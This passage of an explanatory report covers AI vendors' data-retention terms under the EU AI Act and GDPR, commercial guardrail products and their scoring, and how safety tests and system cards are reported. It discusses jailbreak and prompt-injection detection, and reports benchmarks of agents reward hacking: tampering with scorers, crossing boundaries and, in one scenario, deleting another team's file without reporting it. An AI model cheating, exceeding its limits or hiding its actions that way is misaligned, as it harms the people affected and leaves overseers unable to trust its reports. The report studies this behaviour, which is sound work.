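| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Running the service and enforcing its usage policy | Up to 2 years for content flagged as a violation, and up to 7 years for the safety scores |
| Google Gemini API, paid | 55 days | Abuse monitoring | Files and caches have their own periods |
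| Google Vertex AI | Up to 24 hours in a cache | Faster responses | Up to 30 days for suspicious prompts, and 30 days for requests that use Google Search |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | Up to 30 days | Abuse monitoring | Files and stored conversations have their own periods |
| Amazon Bedrock | None by default | Abuse detection is automated and stores no prompts | Customers can turn on logs in their own accounts |

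Google appears twice because it sells its models directly to developers and through Vertex AI, its cloud platform. The retention periods for these two services differ more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, so customers can't tell from the vendor's name alone how long their data will be kept.

The longest of the standard periods, 55 days, is less than a third of the Act's six-month minimum. If the customer complains three months after the refusal, the model developer's copy will normally have been deleted. Even before then, abuse logs are for the vendor's reviewers, and the vendor's customers can't search them as they would a trace. Amazon's optional logs are more useful here because Amazon's customer owns them and sets the retention period.

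Many vendors also offer *zero data retention*, usually to approved customers, which means they store neither the prompt nor the answer after responding. The term has no standard definition, and the arrangements differed in late 2025. OpenAI excluded approved customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs. Microsoft let approved customers turn off the storage and human review of prompts. Vertex AI customers had to disable the cache, obtain an exemption from abuse logging where it applied, and avoid features that store requests, such as search.

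Zero retention also had exceptions. It didn't cover features that need storage, such as uploaded files or batches of requests that run overnight. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers, programs that look for policy violations. OpenAI could keep images that its scans flagged as child sexual abuse material. Anything the agent sent to an outside search engine or MCP server was subject to that service's rules.

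A zero-retention agreement with a model developer also doesn't cover telemetry that the company using the model collects. If the billing company has such an agreement but captures message text in its traces, its observability vendor still receives every conversation. How long a customer's data is kept depends on the copy with the longest retention period.

Vendors that promise to delete data after 30 days usually make an exception for legal orders. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve outputs that it would normally have deleted. The order covered data from API customers who had no part in the dispute, unless they had zero data retention. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new data ended on 26 September.

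### Keeping evidence and protecting personal data

The AI Act requires companies to keep logs, but under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) they may hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and must delete it when they no longer need it for that purpose.

Keeping logs longer protects the people an AI system affects. The customer may not learn for months that the agent used the wrong balance, and without a record she would have little chance of proving it. Silent failures in Wu's assistant went unnoticed for up to 60 days. Short retention can also reward carelessness, because a company that deletes its logs quickly is harder to hold responsible. Logs also help the company show that the agent was right when it was.

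But the log also puts the same customers at risk. Six months of conversations would give the billing company about 182,000 transcripts with names, debts and sometimes the reasons people can't pay, such as illness or divorce. Almost none will ever be used as evidence, but all of them could leak, and the company may find other uses for them, such as deciding whom to chase for payment first. A court can also stop a company from deleting what it has stored, as happened in the lawsuit against OpenAI.

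The GDPR resolves part of this conflict. A legal obligation is a valid reason to keep personal data and can override a customer's request for deletion, so the billing company could refuse to erase a log that Article 19 requires. However, the obligation justifies keeping only the data that the log needs, and data protection law takes precedence over Articles 19 and 26. Authorities might disagree on whether full transcripts are excessive or necessary for an adequate log.

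The draft standards don't specify how many days to keep transcripts, leaving that decision to each company. ISO/IEC's draft requires a company to explain and justify its privacy constraints. According to VDE's summary of that draft, logs should include user IDs only where privacy permits, and only logs with a legal or regulatory purpose belong in long-term storage.

Replacing text with a hash doesn't protect it if the text is predictable. If the original is "You owe €480", someone can hash that sentence with every amount up to €1,000, in one-cent steps, until one matches. A modern computer can check all 100,000 candidates in well under a second. The hash of a predictable sentence should therefore get the same protection as the sentence.

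A better approach is to record only the few facts behind each decision. For the refusal, these would be the invoice's number, version and date, the balance used, the €450 limit, the result of the credit check, the versions of the model and the instructions, and any later correction by an employee. If the billing database keeps old versions of invoices for as long as the log is kept, an investigator can retrieve the €480 invoice without the trace storing a second copy. The log would still contain personal data, but much less than a transcript.

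The company could then delete the conversations after 30 days, except those that are part of a complaint. It should decide this before it starts logging, because text that has become part of the Article 12 log probably has to stay for the full six months. It should also document why the shorter record is enough, since a regulator might disagree. This arrangement works well for a wrong balance, which shows up in the structured fields, but less well if the agent misunderstood the customer's request, because after 30 days without a complaint nobody could check her words.

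## Guardrails that block harmful inputs, outputs and actions

The large cloud platforms all offer guardrails, but they use different harm categories and scoring scales, so customers can't assume that a "medium" setting in one product is equivalent to "medium" in another.

### From a message to a decision

Suppose an angry customer writes to the billing agent: "Fix this today or I'll come to your office and someone will get hurt." Before the model reads the message, the application sends it to a guardrail. A *classifier*, a model trained to sort text into categories, returns a category and a score, such as violence with a severity of 4 on a scale from 0 to 7. The guardrail blocks any message that scores at or above a *threshold* set by the company. A threshold of 4 would block this message, while a threshold of 6 would let it through to the model.

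The application still has to act on the decision. It can block the message and send a fixed reply, or forward the conversation to an employee, which makes more sense when the message contains a threat. It can also remove part of the text and pass on the rest. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, customers can reject inputs that contain personal data or redact the data from the model's responses.

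One product can detect harmful content while another decides how to respond, even when both come from the same vendor. Jonathan (2026), in *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety*, asked on Microsoft's support forum how Content Safety differs from Foundry Guardrails. A Microsoft moderator replied that Content Safety detects harmful content, and Foundry Guardrails applies that detection automatically according to rules the customer sets. A developer who calls Content Safety directly gets a score and has to write the code that acts on it.

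Some checks return only yes or no, so they don't need a threshold. In 2025, Microsoft described its detectors for known text and for *jailbreaks* (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules) as simple classifiers of this kind. A pattern that searches for card numbers works the same way.

### Checks on inputs, tool calls and outputs

Foundry Guardrails can check an agent's work at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. For the billing agent, an input check could catch the threat. A check on the tool's response could catch a prompt injection in an invoice's notes field, and an output check could catch another customer's address.

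Tool calls are harder for an ordinary content classifier because a request to issue a €7,000 credit contains nothing hateful, sexual or violent. The company can write a rule that blocks credits above €100, which will always work if it reads the right field. But the rule can't tell whether a €70 credit is the one the manager asked for. Microsoft sells a check for this, the Task adherence API. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes it as detecting tool use that is misaligned, unintended or premature, and Microsoft says it also looks for tool inputs that don't fit what the user wanted. The accuracy studies discussed below tested prompts and responses, so they are weak evidence about checks like this one.

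Where a guardrail checks content affects how many good answers customers lose. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several positions using Azure AI Content Safety, set to block content of medium severity and above. Four of the eight researchers work at Microsoft, which sells that product. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, with a far higher share of harmful ones than real users would send, and people judged the results. An answer counted as useful if it reached the user, was harmless and addressed the question.

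| Position of the check | Useful answers | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Input only | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Response only | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Input and response | 45.84% | 0.96% |
| Response only, with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% |

Checking inputs prevented so many useful answers probably because current models already handle most harmful prompts safely. The input check blocked prompts that would have received a polite refusal or sensible advice. The response check also allowed more useful answers on a public set of 5,654 prompts with a different filter, although the gap was much smaller (92.55% useful answers, compared with 84.31% for the input check).

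In the last row, a second model rewrote each flagged response and the filter checked the new version. This turned 117 of 120 blocked responses into answers that reviewers judged safe and relevant. The filter missed 30 of the 46 harmful responses, so those were never rewritten. In a separate review, Hu and colleagues found that some rewrites on topics close to self-harm left out information about crisis services.

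A company shouldn't apply this result to an agent that can act. If the billing agent issues the €7,000 credit and then writes its reply, blocking the reply doesn't reverse the credit. Hu and colleagues say that such agents may need checks on inputs or actions.

### Which harms each product looks for

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes the closest thing to a common list of harms. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark used twelve hazard categories. The table compares them with the built-in categories of four commercial products, as of late 2025 for Google and OpenAI. The matches are approximate because each vendor writes its own definitions.

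| MLCommons hazard | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Model Armor | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons | Violence | Violence, misconduct | Dangerous content | Violence, illicit |
| Non-violent crimes, such as fraud | None | Misconduct | Dangerous content | Illicit |
| Sex-related crimes; sexual content | Sexual | Sexual | Sexually explicit | Sexual |
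| Child sexual exploitation | Sexual | Sexual | Separate check | Sexual/minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm | No named category | No named category | Self-harm |
| Hate | Hate | Hate, insults | Hate speech, harassment | Hate, harassment |
| Privacy | Personal-data check | Personal-data filter | Sensitive-data filter | None |
| Intellectual property | Protected-material check | None | None | None |
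| Defamation | None | None | None | None |
| Specialised advice, such as medical or legal | None | None | None | None |

Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guardrail model from Meta, follows the MLCommons list most closely. Its fourteen categories cover all twelve hazards and add elections and the abuse of code interpreters. Customers can fill some gaps in the other products themselves. AWS lets them describe, in plain language, a topic their assistant should avoid, such as investment advice in the case of a bank, and Azure lets them train custom categories.

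Prompt injection is a method of attack rather than a type of harmful content, so it isn't on the MLCommons list. AWS includes prompt attacks among its content filters, while Microsoft uses a separate detector called Prompt Shields. So a customer who turns on "content filtering" may get protection against injection from one vendor but not another.

Missing categories can make a product look much worse in a test. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 2,275 test items about finance, medicine and law. On the prompts, Azure had an F1 score of 14.1% and OpenAI's moderation service 0.5%, compared with their averages of 48.1% and 36.7% on public tests. The harms tested included fraud and unqualified professional advice, and Azure has no built-in category for either.

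Some of the labels in the test are also debatable. One prompt labelled harmful is a request for ways to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, which according to the paper isn't always illegal. The near-zero score is little evidence of how well OpenAI's service finds threats or hate speech, but it does show that a bank would be wrong to rely on the service against fraud.

### Scales and default thresholds

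The next table compares how the products score text and what they do with the score by default. Most of the defaults date from late 2025, and vendors may have changed them since.

| Product | Scale | What it measures | Default threshold | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0 to 7, or 0, 2, 4 and 6 | Severity | Medium and above in Foundry's model filters; none if called directly | Yes, through Foundry Guardrails |
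| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | None, low, medium, high | Confidence | None until the customer sets up a guardrail | If the application submits the text |
| Google Model Armor | Four levels | Confidence | Set by the customer | If the application submits the text |
| Google Gemini safety settings | Negligible, low, medium, high | Probability | Off for newer models | No separate check |
| OpenAI moderation | 0 to 1 for each category | Confidence | OpenAI's own cut-offs | If the application submits the text |
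| Llama Guard 3 | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a probability | Probability | Whichever word is more likely, about 0.5 | Trained on search and code-interpreter calls |

Severity is different from confidence. "You idiots sent the wrong bill" is certainly an insult, but a mild one, so it should get high confidence and low severity. An ambiguous joke that might be a death threat should get low confidence and high severity. A guardrail that blocks anything rated "medium" or above would stop only the insult if it measured confidence, and only the possible threat if it measured severity.

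In Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, severity level 2 includes stereotyping and offensive language, level 4 includes intimidating or demeaning language towards specific groups, and level 6 covers explicit instructions for severe harm. Content that the classifier rates as safe is labelled but not filtered.

Setting names can also mislead. The strictest setting is commonly called "low", meaning a low tolerance for risk, according to *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In Bedrock in 2025, however, the strictest filter strength was "high". An administrator who copied a "low" setting from one of those other platforms to Bedrock could turn a strict filter into a permissive one.

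Even the same classifier can have different defaults in different products. LangWatch, which sells tools for testing AI applications, offers an Azure check that treats severity 1 and above as unsafe unless the user changes the threshold. A message with severity 2 would fail that check but pass Foundry's default filter.

### One message on four scales

Researchers have to put guardrails' scores on one scale before comparing them. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested commercial services and open models on 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They spread Azure's eight levels evenly between 0 and 1, did the same with Model Armor's four levels and the five verbal levels of Lakera Guard (a commercial guardrail), and left OpenAI's scores unchanged.

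Here is how their conversion would treat the threat to the billing company, with invented scores:

| Product | Original result | Converted score |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 4 on a scale of 0 to 7 | 0.572 |
| Google Model Armor | 2 on a scale of 0 to 3 | 0.66 |
| Lakera Guard | "Likely", the third of five levels | 0.50 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With a common threshold of 0.5, the first three products flag the message and OpenAI's doesn't. At 0.6, only Model Armor flags it. The products' ratings of the message are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the threshold chosen after the conversion.

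The converted numbers are also less comparable than they look. Azure's 0.572 is a position on a severity scale, not a 57.2% chance of harm. The conversion also assumes that severity levels are evenly spaced, but the step from 1 to 2 may represent a smaller increase in harm than the step from 5 to 6. And if a customer uses Azure's shorter scale, the highest possible score is 6, which converts to 0.857 rather than 1.

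Tasawong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using AUPRC, which summarises how well a guardrail separates harmful from harmless text across all possible thresholds. AUPRC depends only on the order of a product's scores, so any conversion that keeps the order gives the same result. But the number of levels still matters. Model Armor's four levels allow only three useful cut-offs, while OpenAI's scores allow thousands, so some of OpenAI's advantage could come from its finer scale.

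The table shows the results for prompts (100 is perfect). The last column covers English-language requests for content that breaks local norms or taboos.

| Guardrail | General, English | General, Southeast Asian languages | Local norms, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 56.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 45.5 |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 72.6 | 30.0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 37.6 |
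| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 40.1 |

Every guardrail did worse outside English, and the drop was much larger when the harm depended on local knowledge. Human annotators often disagreed about these cases, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family. The test counts prompts in the disputed "sensitive" category as safe.

The usual threshold of 0.5 may also be a poor choice. Tasawong and colleagues got the best F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 and Google's open model ShieldGemma with a threshold of about 0.1. A company that runs one of these models can choose its own threshold by testing several on a sample of its messages.

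### Why most flags can be false alarms

A guardrail can do well in a test and still be wrong about most of the messages it flags in use, because harmful messages are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and a guardrail catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It correctly flags 900 messages, misses 100, and wrongly flags 19,980. Only 900 of its 20,880 flags are right, or about 4.3%.

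In a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same guardrail would produce 900 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, so nearly 98% of its flags would be right. The guardrail is no worse in real use, but more of its flags are wrong because far more of the messages are harmless. For half its flags to be right in real use, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

Checking each flag for one minute would take 348 hours. If the company blocks automatically instead, 19,980 customers with ordinary questions get no answer.

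Unit 42 measured both kinds of error on three unnamed cloud platforms. It used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones, with every filter at its strictest setting, and finished before 10 March 2025. The last three columns apply the input filters' rates to the million messages above.

| Platform | False alarms | Malicious prompts caught | Wrong flags per million | Misses per million | Share of flags that are right |
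|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% | 999 | 472 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 91% | 5,994 | 89 | 13% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 93% | 130,869 | 73 | 0.7% |

Platform 3 caught only two more of the 123 malicious prompts than Platform 2, but it flagged 131 harmless prompts, compared with Platform 2's six. Of these, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review code. A billing company would see few such prompts, so its false-alarm rate could be different. The vendors have also had more than a year and a half to change their filters. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how any vendor's current product performs than of how strict settings can add many false alarms while catching few more malicious prompts.

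The output filters caught at most two of the 123 cases, but the model had often refused to help, so there was nothing harmful to catch. A low count alone therefore doesn't show that an output filter is weak.

The best guardrail also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. These are some of the average error rates:

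| Model | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |

Hu combines the two errors into an expected cost per message:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. If 5% of messages are harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo-2-7B has an expected loss of 0.120 per message and Qwen2.5-32B has 0.181, so OLMo is better even though it misses more than half of the harmful messages. If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, OLMo's expected loss rises to 0.364 and Qwen's only to 0.220.

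For the billing company, where one message in a thousand is harmful, Qwen is the better choice only if a miss is at least about 194 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be the case for a threat of violence but hardly for an insult, so the company could reasonably use different thresholds for threats and insults.

Hu also tested four models built as guardrails. All four had fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which partly explains its misses. The general-purpose models in the main ranking are small and date from 2024. Two of them were sensitive to the wording of the test, and in some cases swapping the letters for the two answers reversed their main type of error. The spread between models matters more than the individual rates, and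 an overall accuracy score would hide it.

A model's stated confidence can help people decide what to review. When Hu removed the half of the items that Gemma-2-9B was least confident about, the error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. Reviewers can't realistically check half of a million messages, but they can use the same ranking to decide which of the 20,880 flags to look at first.

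### Tests by companies that sell guardrails

Companies that sell guardrails also publish comparisons, and their own products tend to come first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, put DKnownAI Guard ahead of Lakera, AWS and Azure. GuardionAI's undated *Prompt Security Leaderboard* has its own ModernGuard at the top. Both tested the AWS and Azure products, with very different results:

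| Product | Attacks caught, DKnownAI's test | Attacks caught, GuardionAI's test | False alarms, DKnownAI's test | False alarms, GuardionAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 0.3% |
| Azure | 83.9% | 27.9% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| The seller's own product | 96.5% | 84.6% | 9.6% | 16.3% |

Test results for the same AWS product differ by more than 80 percentage points, so customers can't judge its quality from them. Much of the difference probably comes from the settings. Li and colleagues counted a message as blocked if any AWS filter flagged it, including those for hate and violence, or if Azure rated its severity above zero. GuardionAI turned on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks and used medium or medium-high sensitivity. The prompts also differed. DKnownAI's set mixed attacks on agents with requests for harmful content, while GuardionAI's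 included conversations that became malicious only gradually.

DKnownAI's lead is also smaller than the ranking suggests. Its test had only 166 harmless messages, of which DKnownAI Guard let through 150 and AWS 149. The people who built the test decided which messages counted as harmless, and they relabelled data originally marked as harmful. Changing one label could have tied AWS with DKnownAI Guard on this measure.

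GuardionAI ranks products by F1 score, which understates how much false alarms from its own product, ModernGuard, would matter in use. In the million-message example, neither ModernGuard nor the AWS product would suit the billing company at these settings. ModernGuard would catch 846 of the 1,000 harmful messages, but its false alarm rate of 16.3% would produce about 163,000 wrong flags. AWS, with a rate of 0.3%, would produce about 3,000 wrong flags but catch only 57 harmful messages.

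Researchers who build guardrails can have the same advantage on their own tests, even if they sell nothing. Choi and colleagues reported that their model beat WildGuard, an open guardrail model, by 93.3% to 84.4% on prompts in their own test. On public tests, its lead on prompts was only 85.7% to 84.2%, and WildGuard was slightly ahead on responses, by 78.8% to 78.5%. The larger lead on their own test was to be expected, because they had produced the model's training data in much the same way as the test. They did report the less flattering public results next to their own, which GuardionAI's leaderboard doesn't do.

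Vendors' headline figures are even harder to use. AWS says Bedrock Guardrails helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, but it gives no false-alarm rate with that figure. A filter could block 100% of harmful content by blocking everything. A customer can learn more by running a few hundred of its own messages through each product at the settings it plans to use, with enough harmless messages to measure a false-alarm rate well below 1%.

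### Guardrail decisions in traces

When a customer complains, the company needs to know whether a guardrail blocked the customer's message, and why. If an input guardrail blocked it, the trace may show only a 0.2-second agent run with no model call. The trace may contain no error, because nothing failed technically.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no agreed format for recording guardrail decisions. OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions had no span for guardrails in the versions published before they moved to their own repository. A draft proposal to OpenTelemetry would add attributes for threat detection, including the rule that applied, its severity and the action taken. For now, a company could record a guardrail check's name, score and label in OpenTelemetry's evaluation event, but the event has no field for the threshold or for what the application did next.

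Vendors have therefore made their own formats. Microsoft's telemetry library creates a separate span for each guardrail check, which Microsoft says should be a child of the step it protects. The span records the decision, and each problem found becomes an event called `microsoft.security.finding`. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires each finding to have a risk category and a severity, and allows a score and the policy's name and version.

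Findings in Microsoft's format have no field for a risk score's original scale or the threshold. In Microsoft's example, an Azure Content Safety check has a risk score of 0.95, although Azure's text classifier scores severity from 0 to 7. An engineer reading the finding couldn't tell how 0.95 was calculated or how close the message came to passing.

OpenInference has a simpler format. *GUARDRAIL Spans* (2026), a reposted guide to it, requires only that the span have the type `GUARDRAIL`. It lists the checked text and the result as common attributes but has no fixed fields for category, score or action. NVIDIA uses the GenAI conventions for the token counts and settings of model calls in NeMo Guardrails, its guardrail software, but the product's experimental engine also creates its own spans. A company that uses all three would have to translate their records before it could count the messages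 its guardrails blocked.

The billing company can add the missing details itself: the guardrail's version, the category, the original score and its scale, the threshold, and the action taken. It should also configure its collector to keep every trace that contains a block, since sampling could otherwise discard some of them.

It also helps to record the score of each message that passed. Suppose the company wants to lower its threshold for violence from 4 to 2. With three months of scores, it can count how many more messages the new threshold would have blocked and read a sample to estimate how many were harmless. If it had stored only the decisions, it would have to lower the threshold first and learn the effects from its customers.

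## Safety tests and how developers report the results

A safety test measures how a model behaves, with or without guardrails. Developers run these tests before a release and publish the results in a *system card*, which also describes the model's risks and safeguards. Outside organisations run their own tests. Results with the same name often come from tests that measure different things.

### What a safety test consists of

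To test whether its agent keeps to the €100 limit on credits, the billing company could write *scenarios*, situations in which the agent might fail. In one, a customer disputes €180 and pleads for the full amount, which the credit tool would accept.

The *test setup* is everything around the model, such as its instructions, its tools, the number of steps it may take and any guardrails. A grader, which can be a program, a person or a language model, decides whether each run passed. For example, a program that looks only for single credits above €100 would wrongly pass an agent that exceeded a €100 limit by issuing two credits of €90.

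The result is an estimated rate. If the agent never breaks the limit in 100 runs, its true rate could still be almost 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 30 breaches in 1,000 disputes. This assumes the runs are independent. Ten scenarios repeated ten times also give 100 runs, but they reveal less about situations the company didn't think of.

Small differences between models' test results may be due to chance. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published counts of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%), according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the tests (茄子, 2026). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 11% to 17% and 10% to 16%. These overlap too much for the test to show which model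 cheats more.

### AILuminate

The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons is the closest thing to a common safety test for chat models. Version 1.0 has more than 24,000 prompts per language in the twelve hazard categories described earlier. Half are public, so developers can practise on them. The official test uses the other 12,000, which MLCommons keeps private so that nobody can train a model on them.

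AILuminate uses artificial prompts that, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, imitate a user with malicious or vulnerable intent and at most moderate knowledge. Each test is one message and one response, so the benchmark can't detect a model that complies only on the fifth request. It also doesn't test agents.

Several language models trained as safety evaluators grade the responses together. MLCommons then compares the share of violating responses with that of a *reference system*, which it builds from the two safest "accessible" models on the benchmark. Accessible models are open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The last column shows the grades for a hypothetical reference with 240 violations in 12,000 responses, or 2%.

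| Grade | Rule | Violations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12 to 119 |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times | More than 720 |

Only the top grade has a fixed limit, and the limits for the other grades change with the reference. A model with 100 violations would be Very Good in this example, but if better small models lowered the reference to 150, the same model would drop to Good. A grade therefore needs a date and a version next to it.

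As of September 2025, MLCommons' English results covered 15 systems, none of which received a grade of Excellent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE received Very Good. Eight systems received Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Only OLMo 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, received Poor. These are all models from 2024, so the results are little help to someone choosing a model in December 2026.

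It does contain one useful experiment, in which Mistral Large and Ministral 8B, two models from the French developer Mistral, were each graded Fair by themselves and Good with a filter on their outputs. Customers who use either model without the filter shouldn't rely on the better grade.

MLCommons also has a draft jailbreak test, version 0.5, which measures how much a system's safety falls under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good in normal use, but safety fell for every model tested with jailbreaks. Customers can't look up how a particular product did, because MLCommons limits the draft to open-weight models and removes their names. A test for agents is still in development, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

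AILuminate's grades count only violations, so a model that refused every request would be graded Excellent. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a newer index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks.

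### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating by agents

Agents need different tests because an agent can do damage even when every sentence it writes is harmless. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures *reward hacking*, where an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

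Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
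| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, almost reaching Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. A model's developer is also a poor guide to its result, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

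Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan also has a personal connection to OpenAI, whose models came first in the cheating test. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists Zico Kolter as co-founder and chief scientist, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety and security committee.

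None of this shows that the results are biased. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly on prompt injection even though Gray Swan is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, which lets outsiders check the arithmetic but not whether the scenarios are fair. It keeps the scenarios private to stop models from training on them. To test whether the ranking holds, another group would have to write its own scenarios.

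### Why cheating rates differ so much between tests

Other researchers have measured cheating too, with very different results:

| Test | Tasks | Cheating | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Ordinary agent work | 0.8% to 62.8% | Runs, averaged over scenarios |
| UK AISI | Cybersecurity | 7.8% to 14.1% | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
| NIST | Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | 0.3% | Logs |
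| Dreadnode | Hacking exercises | 37.1% | Successful runs |

The NIST and Dreadnode figures come from Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The 15.4-point difference is 37.1% of the passes. The cheating rate can therefore be reported as 37% of passes or 15% of all runs.

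Instructions also made a large difference. When Kouremetis forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Two developers could therefore report very different rates for equally honest models if only one included such a warning in its test. The study ran each model once on each task under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs, so a single run changes a model's rate under one prompt by more than four percentage points.

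Reported cheating rates also depend on how well the grader detects cheating. UK AISI uses a language model to read the agent's reasoning and actions, and it calls its rates lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. NIST had people confirm each case its tool found, which removes false alarms but can't recover cases the tool missed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers and found that 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, as quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). A grader that relied on the written rationale would have missed the other 28%.

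Cheating can also spoil tests of other things. NIST describes *solution contamination*, in which an agent finds information about the answer that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. If the agent looks up a published solution to a hacking exercise, the test will overstate its hacking skill.

### System cards compared

System cards are long (Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages), and each developer decides what goes into its own. The table compares four developers on the same five questions. The entries for Google and xAI describe cards from November 2025, and both companies have released newer models since.

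| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (June and September 2026) | Google: Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | xAI: Grok 4.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tested, among others | Harmful requests, fraud, safety of minors, misaligned behaviour | Biology, cyberattacks, prompt injection, dishonesty, sabotage | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misaligned behaviour | Harmful requests, prompt injection, dishonesty, weapons, cyberattacks |
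| Testers | OpenAI, with a separate cyber test by UK AISI | Anthropic, with a contribution to one test by the Center for AI Safety | Google, with outside testers including UK AISI | xAI |
| Number of trials | Differs by test | Differs by test; 200 attempts per scenario for prompt injection in coding | Differs by test | Rates only, for most tests |
| Safeguards on or off | Off in UK AISI's cyber test | One model in two versions with different safeguards | Differs by test | xAI tested its biology and chemistry filters separately |
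| Did the model seem to know? | OpenAI reports findings on this | Sometimes, in a 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sometimes | No result given |

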